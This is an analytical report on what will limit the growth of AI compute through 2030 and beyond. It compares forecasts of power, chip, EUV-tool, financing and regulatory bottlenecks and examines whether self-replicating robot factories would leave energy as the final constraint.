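To estimate demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as employees at Meta or Apple reportedly can. Together, these engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The tenfold growth comes from counts of the tokens that Google and the whole industry process.

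If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year. Chips can initially supply 6 billion tokens a second. If demand starts at 4 billion, it would overtake supply in less than five months. If it starts at 200 million, it would take about three years.

The tenfold rate is also uncertain. Small models, which need far less computing per token, may have produced many of the extra tokens. Price cuts caused some of the growth, which would slow if a shortage made tokens more expensive.

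Revenue is firmer evidence because customers paid it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers.

High rents are further evidence that demand was not the limit in 2026. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the price of large blocks of compute available within three to five months at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with the usual $12 billion or so. Customers would hardly pay that premium if they could easily find compute elsewhere. But demand is not guaranteed to keep up if supply grows several-fold by 2030, as forecasts expect.

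### How earlier forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030, measured in FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Power allowed about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and chips about 9 × 10²⁹. The limits from training data and latency were higher. Latency limits the size of a run because some training steps have to happen one after another, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible.

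The Rubin figures used earlier show what that would take. A gigawatt of facility power runs about 200,000 Rubin GPUs, which can do 3.5 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. If they train for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they do

3.5 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16.5 gigawatts and 3.3 million GPUs. Three more years of 40% annual efficiency gains would reduce the power needed to 6 gigawatts.

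Epoch AI's assumptions about power look cautious so far. It expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 had passed 1 gigawatt by November 2026. It also expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. Memory did limit it, but the packaging shortage eased and 3-nanometer wafers ran short instead. The 3.3 million GPUs are a little over half the number of chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The industry could probably make enough by 2030, but one company would have to get all 3.3 million.

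A year later EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the peak facility power of American AI data centers would grow from 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. They reached similar results from chip deliveries, capital spending and data center records. The power used by the largest training run would grow from 100–150 megawatts to over 4 gigawatts.

The 5-gigawatt figure now looks low. If the United States has 70% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, those chips need about 21 gigawatts. Some weren't running yet, but that alone can't explain a fourfold difference. If the power needed doubles every year from 21 gigawatts, it will pass 50 gigawatts in early 2027.

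Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, started from chip production. Dean expected the area of silicon in AI chips to grow 65% a year, held back by packaging and memory, and computing power per unit of area to grow 35%. Together these multiply the world's AI compute by about 2.25 a year. The forecast for the end of 2025 can already be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates:

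| End of 2025, worldwide | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, in H100s | 18 million | 20 million |
| Facility power | 15 GW | 30 GW |

Dean's forecast was nearly right about the amount of computing, but its power estimate was too low by half, mainly because it allows 1 kilowatt for an H100 and its share of the data center instead of about 1.7. A similar correction would raise Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 from 62 gigawatts to more than 100.

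Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to run short before 2028, because AI chips would need at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometer capacity. But the 2026 shortage was only in 3-nanometer wafers, which that estimate didn't count separately.

### The 2026 forecasts on one basis

According to NDTV Profit, Morgan Stanley expects American data-center developers to be 34% short of power through 2028, or about 32 gigawatts, even after counting on-site generation and fuel cells. These figures imply that developers want about 94 gigawatts in total and could power about 62.

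Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts about 95 gigawatts of American data-center capacity at the end of 2027. It assumes that 60% of the capacity developers have scheduled for the next year will open on time, and 50% of the capacity they have scheduled for the next two years.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 gigawatts of US data center capacity in 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect far more. In their forecast for SemiAnalysis, the United States adds 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 in 2030. If additions grew at a steady rate between those years, they would reach about 30 gigawatts in 2027 and 42 in 2028.

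SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) also lists a later article titled *Datacenters 2027: The Year of Acceleration, +50GW in a Single Year*. The title doesn't specify a country. If the 50 gigawatts are worldwide, the figure fits SemiAnalysis' June forecast for the United States, since the 64% share of new AI capacity that the country gets in BloombergNEF's chip scenario would be 32 gigawatts. If they are for the United States alone, SemiAnalysis raised its forecast by about two-thirds within months.

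The next table converts these forecasts to yearly additions in the United States. It treats them all as facility power because most of the forecasters compare them with the grid's supply. If some are IT power, their facility figures would be 20% to 40% higher.

| Forecast | Coverage | US additions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | AI only | 28 GW in 2027 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | AI only | 9 GW on average to 2030 |
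| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | All data centers, after delays | 36 GW in 2027 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centers, including on-site power | 30 GW in 2027, 84 GW in 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis, later in 2026 | Region not named | 32 GW in 2027 if the 50 GW is worldwide |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | All data centers, after energy limits | 14 GW on average to 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley, in NDTV Profit | What developers want and what they can power | 31 GW and 21 GW on average, if the count starts in 2026 |

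Other estimates help in judging whether adding 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027 is plausible. In May, Morgan Stanley expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to add about 20 gigawatts in 2027, according to Bug.hr's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*. SpaceX's plans could add 10 more. The remaining 20 would have to come from everyone else, including Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and China. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) puts the known American pipeline at 45 gigawatts of IT power, or 54 to 63 of facility power. That is less than the additions SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 and 2028 combined.

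### Why the power forecasts differ

Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis nearly agree on how much developers want to build. SemiAnalysis's additions for 2026 to 2028 total about 93 gigawatts, and Morgan Stanley's shortfall implies 94. They differ on whether companies can power it all, which depends mostly on on-site generation.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are as pessimistic about the grid as the bank is. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year, which factories and households need too. Solar and batteries will each add over 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year, but grid operators count only what a plant contributes when supply is tightest. Each new solar farm contributes less than the one before because they all produce power at the same hours. New gas plants will add less than 10 gigawatts a year before 2028.

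They therefore forecast that on-site generation will have to power more than half of new American data centers from 2028, and that the market for the equipment will pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029. They report that companies got around the shortage of large turbines more easily than many had feared, by turning to makers of engines and fuel cells. AI companies also accept more outages than data center operators used to. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its AI sites, which have no backup generators. That reduces the need for spares, which earlier added 35% to the capacity of an off-grid plant.

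SpaceX's Colossus 2 shows how this could fall short, because a company can own enough turbines and still lack permission to run them. The site's 89 turbines can produce about 2.5 gigawatts, but emissions rules require it to phase out all but 1.24 gigawatts of that by July 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Even with another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, the site would then be about 300 megawatts short at full load.

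SpaceX has still raised its target for 2027 from 10 to 13 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis has identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, with 3.6 under construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*.

BloombergNEF is much more doubtful that data centers can be built quickly. It finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop one and other companies take 8.4, and that 52 of the 100 largest American projects belong to companies that have never built one. It estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of data-center demand in a year. At that rate, meeting even BloombergNEF's own forecast would require 48 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2035. Developers have announced 124 gigawatts, but BloombergNEF could match only 56% of that to a start date.

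So far, however, its forecasts have been too low. American capacity at the end of 2025 was 47 gigawatts, 16% more than it had predicted, according to Utility Dive, and in July it raised its forecast for 2030 by 52%. Its forecast of 118 gigawatts for 2030 is also hard to reconcile with Goldman Sachs' forecast of 95 gigawatts for the end of 2027, unless construction slows sharply after that.

### Short of power compared with what?

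Morgan Stanley compares power with developers' plans, but power limits compute only if there are enough chips to use it. At TSMC's late-2025 rate of production, 3-nanometer wafers would supply at most 25 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year worldwide. A 64% share for the United States would be 16 gigawatts, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply enough power for 21 gigawatts. Power could therefore fall 34% short of developers' plans even while chips are scarcer than power. Chip production is growing, though, so power could soon become the scarcer of the two.

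In line with this, the bank doesn't expect the power shortage to disrupt Nvidia's or Broadcom's forecasts for 2027. It worries more about makers of memory, optical parts and power components, whose customers might delay or cancel orders if they can't install equipment on time.

BloombergNEF compares the two limits more directly. In its second scenario, based on a forecast of AI chip sales, the United States adds 207 gigawatts between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limits growth. That is 63 gigawatts more than BloombergNEF thinks energy supplies will allow. BloombergNEF says the real gap is larger because the scenario includes only AI servers.

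Companies could keep the 63 gigawatts of excess chips out of storage by installing more of them abroad or using them to replace worn-out chips in old data centers. Replacing all the American chips sold by the end of 2025 would free about 21 gigawatts, a third of the gap. BloombergNEF also notes that customers may buy fewer chips. Chip sales would then fall to match the available power, and a power shortage would look like weak demand for chips.

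### When EUV tools would become the limit

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expected ASML to be the main limit by 2030 and American power not to be a problem. The table compares his estimate of 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt with his firm's power forecast, on the assumption that AI gets half of all EUV tools and the United States gets 64% of the chips.

| Year | New US data centers (SemiAnalysis, steady growth) | New chips for the US |
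|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 GW | 39 GW |
| 2028 | 42 GW | 48 GW |
| 2029 | 59 GW | 59 GW |
| 2030 | 84 GW | 69 GW |

On these assumptions, EUV tools become the limit around 2029, close to Patel's date. But both columns come from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows only that its views are consistent. If AI companies got 61% of the tools in 2030 instead of half, there would be enough chips. Faster tools would also delay the limit. And if BloombergNEF is right about power, the United States will add around 14 gigawatts a year, and EUV tools will be far from limiting growth.

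The two camps therefore disagree more about power than about chips. If on-site generation can grow to tens of gigawatts a year, the shortage late in the decade is likely to be of chips rather than power; otherwise, it is likely to be of power.

### Money as the limit

At $50 billion per gigawatt, 50 gigawatts of AI data centers would cost $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Some of the 50 gigawatts will be ordinary data centers, and companies spread the spending over several years, but growth on this scale still needs far more money than the industry spends now.

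Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the limit soon. It follows a single case. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data-center investment in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly that much:

- $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company buys the systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments.
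- $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use.

Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the first loan if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centers. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. The lenders without that support are also repaid last, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference in interest rates.

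Companies can afford that difference only while compute is scarce. A company that borrows $50 billion for a gigawatt and repays it evenly over five years owes $25 billion on average, so an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest costs it about $0.7 billion a year. If it earns $12 billion a year in revenue and spends $10 billion on hardware, the extra interest takes about a third of the remaining $2 billion, before electricity costs. The extra interest would matter little at SpaceX's reported rents.

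The case shows that lenders will fund one fast-growing company with rich suppliers behind it. It is weaker evidence that they would do so in a slump, because Broadcom and Google sell to the same market and their business could suffer just when they had to pay. In introducing a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck. It cited McKinsey's projection of 156 gigawatts of data-center demand by 2030, which could require nearly $7 trillion. Money may well limit companies like these while Google and Anthropic are waiting for chips.

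### Local bans and the Texas pause

*Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, from Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, counts 42 local bans on data centers over 58 days in June and July 2026. A count of bans doesn't show how much capacity they stopped. The headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives a larger total. A SemiAnalysis article disputes that moratoriums are killing the American buildout.

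A ban in one county mostly moves a project to another, as a local power shortage does. Bans would lower the national total only if they covered so many good sites that companies ran out of alternatives, or if moving delayed projects by years. The effect would appear late, because builders already have permits for most of what will open in 2027.

Texas matters more because several forecasts depend on it. In May, Goldman Sachs expected data centers to strain the Texas grid only slightly because of the power plants planned there. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that developers were planning on-site plants of more than 5 gigawatts in the state because permits were easier to get. Both were published before Governor Abbott paused grid approvals in August.

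Texas is issuing environmental permits again, but the freeze on grid approvals remains. If Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, keeps her promise to wait for new laws, the freeze could last well into 2027. That would push more developers toward on-site power or other states.

Political limits are hard to separate from limits on electricity supply in these cases. A missing air permit keeps a turbine from generating electricity just as a late delivery does, but a legislature can fix a permit problem much faster than a factory can fix a delivery delay.

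### What would refute each forecast

| Forecaster | Expected limit | Years | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Power, then chips, for the largest training run | 2030 | A company has power for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP but can't get the chips |
| Dean | Packaging and memory, then wafers | To 2027, then later | Wafers run short before 2028, as they did in 2026 |
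| Morgan Stanley, in NDTV Profit | US power | Through 2028 | Developers power nearly all of the 94 GW they want |
| BloombergNEF | US power | To 2033 | US capacity passes 118 GW well before 2030, or powered space stands empty for lack of chips |
| Goldman Sachs | Construction delays, and power in some regions | 2026–2027 | Much more than 60% of the capacity due within a year opens on time |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | The grid, but not total power | From 2027 | Chips pile up in storage because on-site generators lack equipment, gas or permits |
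| Patel | EUV tools | About 2028–2030 | Chipmakers postpone EUV deliveries, or have enough tools while another input holds back AI chips |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Supply of compute, not demand | Near future | Rents fall while working chips and powered space stand idle |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | Not financing | Near future | Leading AI companies have chips and power lined up but can't borrow |
| The Information | Capital | To 2030 | Most projects with full funding still wait for chips or power |

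## Would self-replicating factories leave energy as the last limit?

Forecasts to 2030 assume that people build the fabs and power plants. If robots built them, both could multiply much faster, and some people argue that energy would then be the only lasting limit on AI compute. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to design, build and run factories, using robots for the physical work.
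2. Robots build more robots, machine tools and fabs, so output no longer depends on the number of human workers.
3. Each generation of machines helps to build the next, so output keeps doubling.
4. Chips become cheap, because machines can build as many fabs as anyone wants.
5. Machines can't make more sunlight, fuel or land, so energy stays scarce after everything else is plentiful.

Steps 4 and 5 are the weakest. Step 4 assumes that machines can reproduce everything a fab depends on. Step 5 treats energy as fixed, but robots that can build fabs can presumably build power plants too.

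### Where the argument comes from

Two of the ideas behind self-replicating factories come from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he described an automaton that builds a copy of itself by following stored instructions, then copies the instructions. He also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would start from about 100 tons of equipment and copy itself in about a year. Freitas and Merkle surveyed many such designs in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

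Forethought, a research group, applied the idea to AI in 2025. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes rapid AI progress that comes from software alone, from software and better chip designs, or from both plus a rapid expansion of chip production. Only the last needs many more fabs. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, because costs fall as producers gain experience. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, the number of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, so some physical limit has to stop the growth.

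Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates of how fast machines could multiply. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses US government records of what 398 industries buy from each other and what equipment they own. It replaces the industries' workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing but otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. The calculation allows for construction delays and poorer ores. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds estimates for the transition from today's economy, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets producers change their methods to suit robots.

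| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | 9–14 months |
| 2017 methods, people consume part of the output | 1.2–2.2 years |
| 2017 methods, without fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Methods changed to suit robots | 4–8 months |
| Electricity supply during the transition | About 4 years, then 2 |

According to Part 1, a doubling time of about a year agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years now and about a thousand years in the farming era. According to Binder, today's economy grows more slowly than the one-year estimate because building many more factories is pointless when nobody is available to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

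According to a comment posted with a Forethought podcast about Binder's work, the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, but their result also depends on production being fully automated.

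### When machines build both fabs and power plants

A two-sector model shows what happens to the limit when robots can build both chips and power supply. Suppose there are 10 gigawatts of chips and 10 of power. Adding a gigawatt of chips takes 1 unit of robot work, including a share of the work to build the fab, and adding a gigawatt of power takes 3. The robots can do 40 units of work in the first year.

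If the robots split their work equally between chips and power, they add 20 gigawatts of chips but only 6.7 gigawatts of power, so most of the new chips sit idle. If they instead put 30 units of work into power and 10 into chips, they add 10 gigawatts of each and can run all the new chips. The robots also build more robots, so the work they can do doubles every year. The last column shows what happens if there are only enough sites for 100 gigawatts of power plants.

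| Year | Robot work | Compute, sites plentiful | Compute, sites for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2 | 80 | 40 GW | 40 GW |
| 3 | 160 | 80 GW | 80 GW |
| 4 | 320 | 160 GW | 100 GW |
| 5 | 640 | 320 GW | 100 GW |

While sites last, the total amount of robot work limits growth, rather than power or chips alone. Power takes three-quarters of that work every year, but an extra supply of either power or chips would let the robots add more compute. If a gigawatt of power took 7 units of work instead of 3, the robots would spend seven-eighths of their work on power. They would add 5 gigawatts of compute in the first year instead of 10, but the amount they add could still double every year.

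Energy becomes the last limit in the fourth year if sites run out. The last 20 gigawatts take only 80 of the robots' 320 units of work. The other 240 units can't add compute unless the robots find new sites or make chips that do more computation per watt.

Real industries show a similar pattern. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. The table gives the results converted to days.

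| Industry | With today's energy sources | With solar power and no fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 | 572 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Compute | 10 | 10 |

When Part 4 makes energy free in an economy with today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 7 months to 5.5. Machine tools and steel then hold growth back. The best support for calling energy the limit is that solar power is by far the slowest to reproduce, so a solar economy would have to devote much of its industry to energy. Free energy would help that economy more, because its doubling time starts at 17 months.

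The 10-day figure for compute means that building another data center, including all the work its suppliers do, uses about as much computing as that data center can supply in 10 days. It doesn't measure how long the chips take to make, so it isn't a reason to worry less about chip supply.

### How fast solar power could multiply

The energy payback time of a solar panel is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If panels pay back their energy in T years and all of it goes into making more panels, their number can grow at a rate of at most 1/T a year:

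shortest doubling time = 0.69 × T

Today's large silicon solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so they could double in a little over 8 months at best. But electricity that runs AI chips can't also make panels. If half the output goes to other uses, the doubling time rises to 17 months, and if 90% does, it rises to 7 years.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that this energy requirement makes the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory longer than the article suggests. In response, Part 4 proposes a different kind of panel. Most of a normal panel's mass helps it last 25 years outdoors, but an economy that doubles every few months has little use for that durability. Binder's design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter, lasts one year and unrolls across the ground, where steel staples hold it down. Two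 thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, generate the electricity. Iron-air batteries store power for the night.

With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, this system pays back its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. Part 4 therefore adds a term that rises with the growth rate g, measured per day:

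payback time = 10.4 + 154g

Growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so at the maximum

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is g ≈ 0.054 per day, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise that to 16 days, and slow transport could raise it to about a month.

Nobody has built this system. Binder designed it with help from the AI model Claude, the perovskite cells are not yet in large-scale use, and laboratories have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. The estimate of two weeks is therefore speculative. It is safer to conclude that a payback time of one year reflects how people use panels today and could fall substantially.

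### How many doublings are left?

A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over day and night. Binder's panels would turn 25% of that into electricity and lose a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, leaving 40 watts. At that rate, covering all 149 million square kilometers of Earth's land would supply about 6 petawatts (6 million gigawatts).

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts of facility power. The table shows how many times that demand could double before AI used all the power that a given share of the land could supply.

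| Land covered | Power | Doublings from 30 GW | Reached, if power doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 TW | 7.6 | 2033 |
| 1% | 60 TW | 11.0 | 2036 |
| 10% | 600 TW | 14.3 | 2040 |
| All | 6,000 TW | 17.6 | 2043 |

One percent of the land is an area slightly smaller than Mongolia. Solar panels there would capture about 0.2% of the sunlight that falls on land and produce three times the world's total energy use. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts that use at 20 terawatts. At the two-year doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels, AI would not reach 1% until the late 2040s. The dates only illustrate how quickly repeated doubling uses up a large resource.

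AI could also grow for a while without any new power plants. The world's electricity use averages about 3.6 terawatts, or 120 times what those chips needed. AI companies could in principle double their power use almost seven times by outbidding other buyers, though governments would probably intervene long before that.

Land has several rivals as the last limit:

| Candidate | Where it would limit power | Doublings from 30 GW | Ways around it |
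|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium and iodine reserves | 60–70 TW | 11 | Other panel designs, iodine from seawater |
| Copper reserves | About 1,100 TW | 15 | Aluminum wiring, poorer ores |
| Waste heat, if power isn't solar | About 2,000 TW | 16 | Solar power, computing in space |
| Land | 6,000 TW | 17.6 | Panels at sea or in orbit |

The mineral limits come from the amounts that Part 4 says its solar power system would need, so engineers could avoid some of them with a different design. Oil would run short much sooner. According to Part 1, the remaining oil could be enough to build about one more copy of the world's present capital stock, but not four. Natural gas and coal would last longer, though burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate.

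Waste heat is a different kind of limit, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 more watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. Fission or fusion plants that released 2,000 terawatts would add the same amount directly. Energy Central calculates that total energy use would reach that level in 2225 if it keeps growing tenfold every century. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

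Compute could keep growing after the power supply stops growing. A comment on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites the paper's estimate that chip technology could improve at most a millionfold. If all of that improvement went into computation per watt, compute could double 20 more times, which is more doublings than covering all the land with solar panels would allow.

### Can a fab copy itself?

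A self-replicating factory system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with high closure can still depend on outside suppliers. Suppose a system weighs 100,000 tons and has 99% closure by weight, so each copy needs 1,000 tons of imported parts. If suppliers can deliver only 8,000 tons a year, at most eight copies can be added each year. The table starts with one system and assumes that the number of systems would double every year if imports didn't limit it.

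| Year | 99% closure | 99.9% closure | 100% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 40 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 64 | 368 | 1,024 |

Raising closure from 99% to 99.9% lets the same imports support ten times as many copies, which is only 3.3 more doublings. After that, the number of systems grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. Doubling can continue only if the suppliers grow too, or if the system starts making the missing parts or doing without them.

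EUV tools show how small that missing share can be. Patel estimates that about $1.2 billion of these tools can make enough chips each year for a gigawatt of AI data centers, which costs $50 billion. Over ten years, the tools would help produce $500 billion of data centers, so they account for about 0.24% of the cost. A robot economy that could make everything except EUV tools would have over 99.7% closure by value, but it would still have to wait for ASML to supply them.

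An EUV tool would be hard to copy because its parts are so specialized. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the tool works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors that Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometer. Robots would have to copy Zeiss's machines and measuring instruments, then the suppliers of that equipment. The materials would also be hard to make, because wafer silicon can contain only about one foreign atom per billion, and the gases, chemicals and containers that touch it must be extremely clean.

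A fab also depends on knowledge that nobody has fully written down. A leading-edge chip takes thousands of steps and can have a hundred layers, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips work (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, 90% work. Engineers find many of the necessary adjustments by trial and error on particular machines.

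Capable AI might learn these adjustments faster than people do, but having the right machines isn't enough. The Japanese company Rapidus has EUV tools running and has made a 2-nanometer prototype, but *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company has no committed customer for volume production.

Fabs are already highly automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. People mostly maintain the equipment, investigate defects and improve the process. Robots could take over that work and build new fabs, but those fabs would still be far from making their own lithography machines.

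One reader of Part 1 argued that doubling leading-edge chip production was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by building more in advance. The reader answered that this depends on whether extra spending can speed up such a complex industry, and that chips might become the obstacle only after several doublings.

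Binder's data can't settle this because they group all kinds of chips into a few broad industries, which hides a shortage of one machine from one company. He accepted that he could be missing such a bottleneck. His argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI compute, because a factory robot could run on an older kind of chip, as another reader suggested, while AI companies want the best ones.

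If EUV tools stayed scarce, robots could build many fabs that use older processes, which don't need EUV. Chips from those fabs use more power for the same work, so the EUV shortage could make energy the limit sooner.

### Process times, learning and regulation

More robots can't speed up some processes much. If a wafer needs 2,000 steps that take an hour each on average, including waiting, it spends 83 days in the fab. Silicon carbide works better than silicon in power electronics, but Part 4 avoids it because the crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks.

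The faster the economy grows, the more is lost by waiting for a fab to be built. Part 1 treats the average delay on a building as half its construction time, because materials arrive throughout the work. A fab that takes two years to build therefore ties up its materials for one year on average. In an economy that doubles every year, those materials could have doubled in that time, so the fab in effect uses twice the materials it contains. If the economy doubled every four months, the same fab would in effect use eight times the materials it contains.

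Binder answers that robots would build faster. Part 1 suggests that most factories would take three to six months, and cites Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days. A fab would probably take longer because it needs much cleaner rooms and more delicate equipment than a car factory. Such delays lower the growth rate but don't set a final limit.

Learning takes time too, because engineers need the results of one batch before they can improve the next. If a new process needs ten rounds of changes and each takes three months, the work takes two and a half years. Running a hundred fabs at once would let engineers test more ideas per round but wouldn't shorten the rounds. According to the same comment on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, better ASML machines would take longer than better chip designs because the machines often require new fabs.

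Binder has a better reply to the objection that robots won't be able to do every task. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. The logic is the same as for closure. Twenty-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings, but Binder expects AI to automate the remaining tasks by then.

Regulation could stop the process earlier. Binder thinks it would mostly cause delay, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would become far richer. That is plausible for steel and robots but less convincing for advanced chips, because governments that control the export of EUV tools can decide who gets them and have blocked their sale to China.

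### Terafab

The largest fab plan of 2026 is Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX in Texas. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wants it to make a terawatt of AI chips a year. When he announced it in March, he estimated world output at about 20 gigawatts a year, a fiftieth of that target. He expected 100 to 200 gigawatts a year of chips to stay on Earth and most of the rest to go into space "because of power constraints on the ground," according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. His plan follows the same reasoning as the argument above, that chips will be cheap and plentiful but Earth won't have enough power for them.

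But Terafab would not be self-replicating. It would make logic, memory and the masks that carry circuit patterns, then package and test the chips in the same complex, but its machines would come from outside suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that these include ASML for EUV tools and Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron for other equipment. Intel would supply the production process.

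| | Plan | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First test chip | Around the second quarter of 2027, in Austin | Not made |
| First EUV tool | Mid-2027, according to unofficial sources | Not delivered |
| Volume production | Late 2028, with "big error bars" | Not started |
| Process | Intel's 14A | Intel joined in April |
| Work with TSMC | TSMC might use part of the site | Under discussion |
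| A million wafers a month | By 2032 or later | Not started |

Of the million wafers a month, 700,000 would be for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. It gives 2032 as the target date, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it later. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, can make about 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month. The logic wafers would be more than twice TSMC's N3 output at the end of 2025.

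Even a million wafers a month would fall far short of a terawatt a year with chips like today's. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers:

- Logic: 3.6 million wafers a year ÷ 61,000 ≈ 59 gigawatts
- Memory: 8.4 million wafers a year ÷ 170,000 ≈ 49 gigawatts

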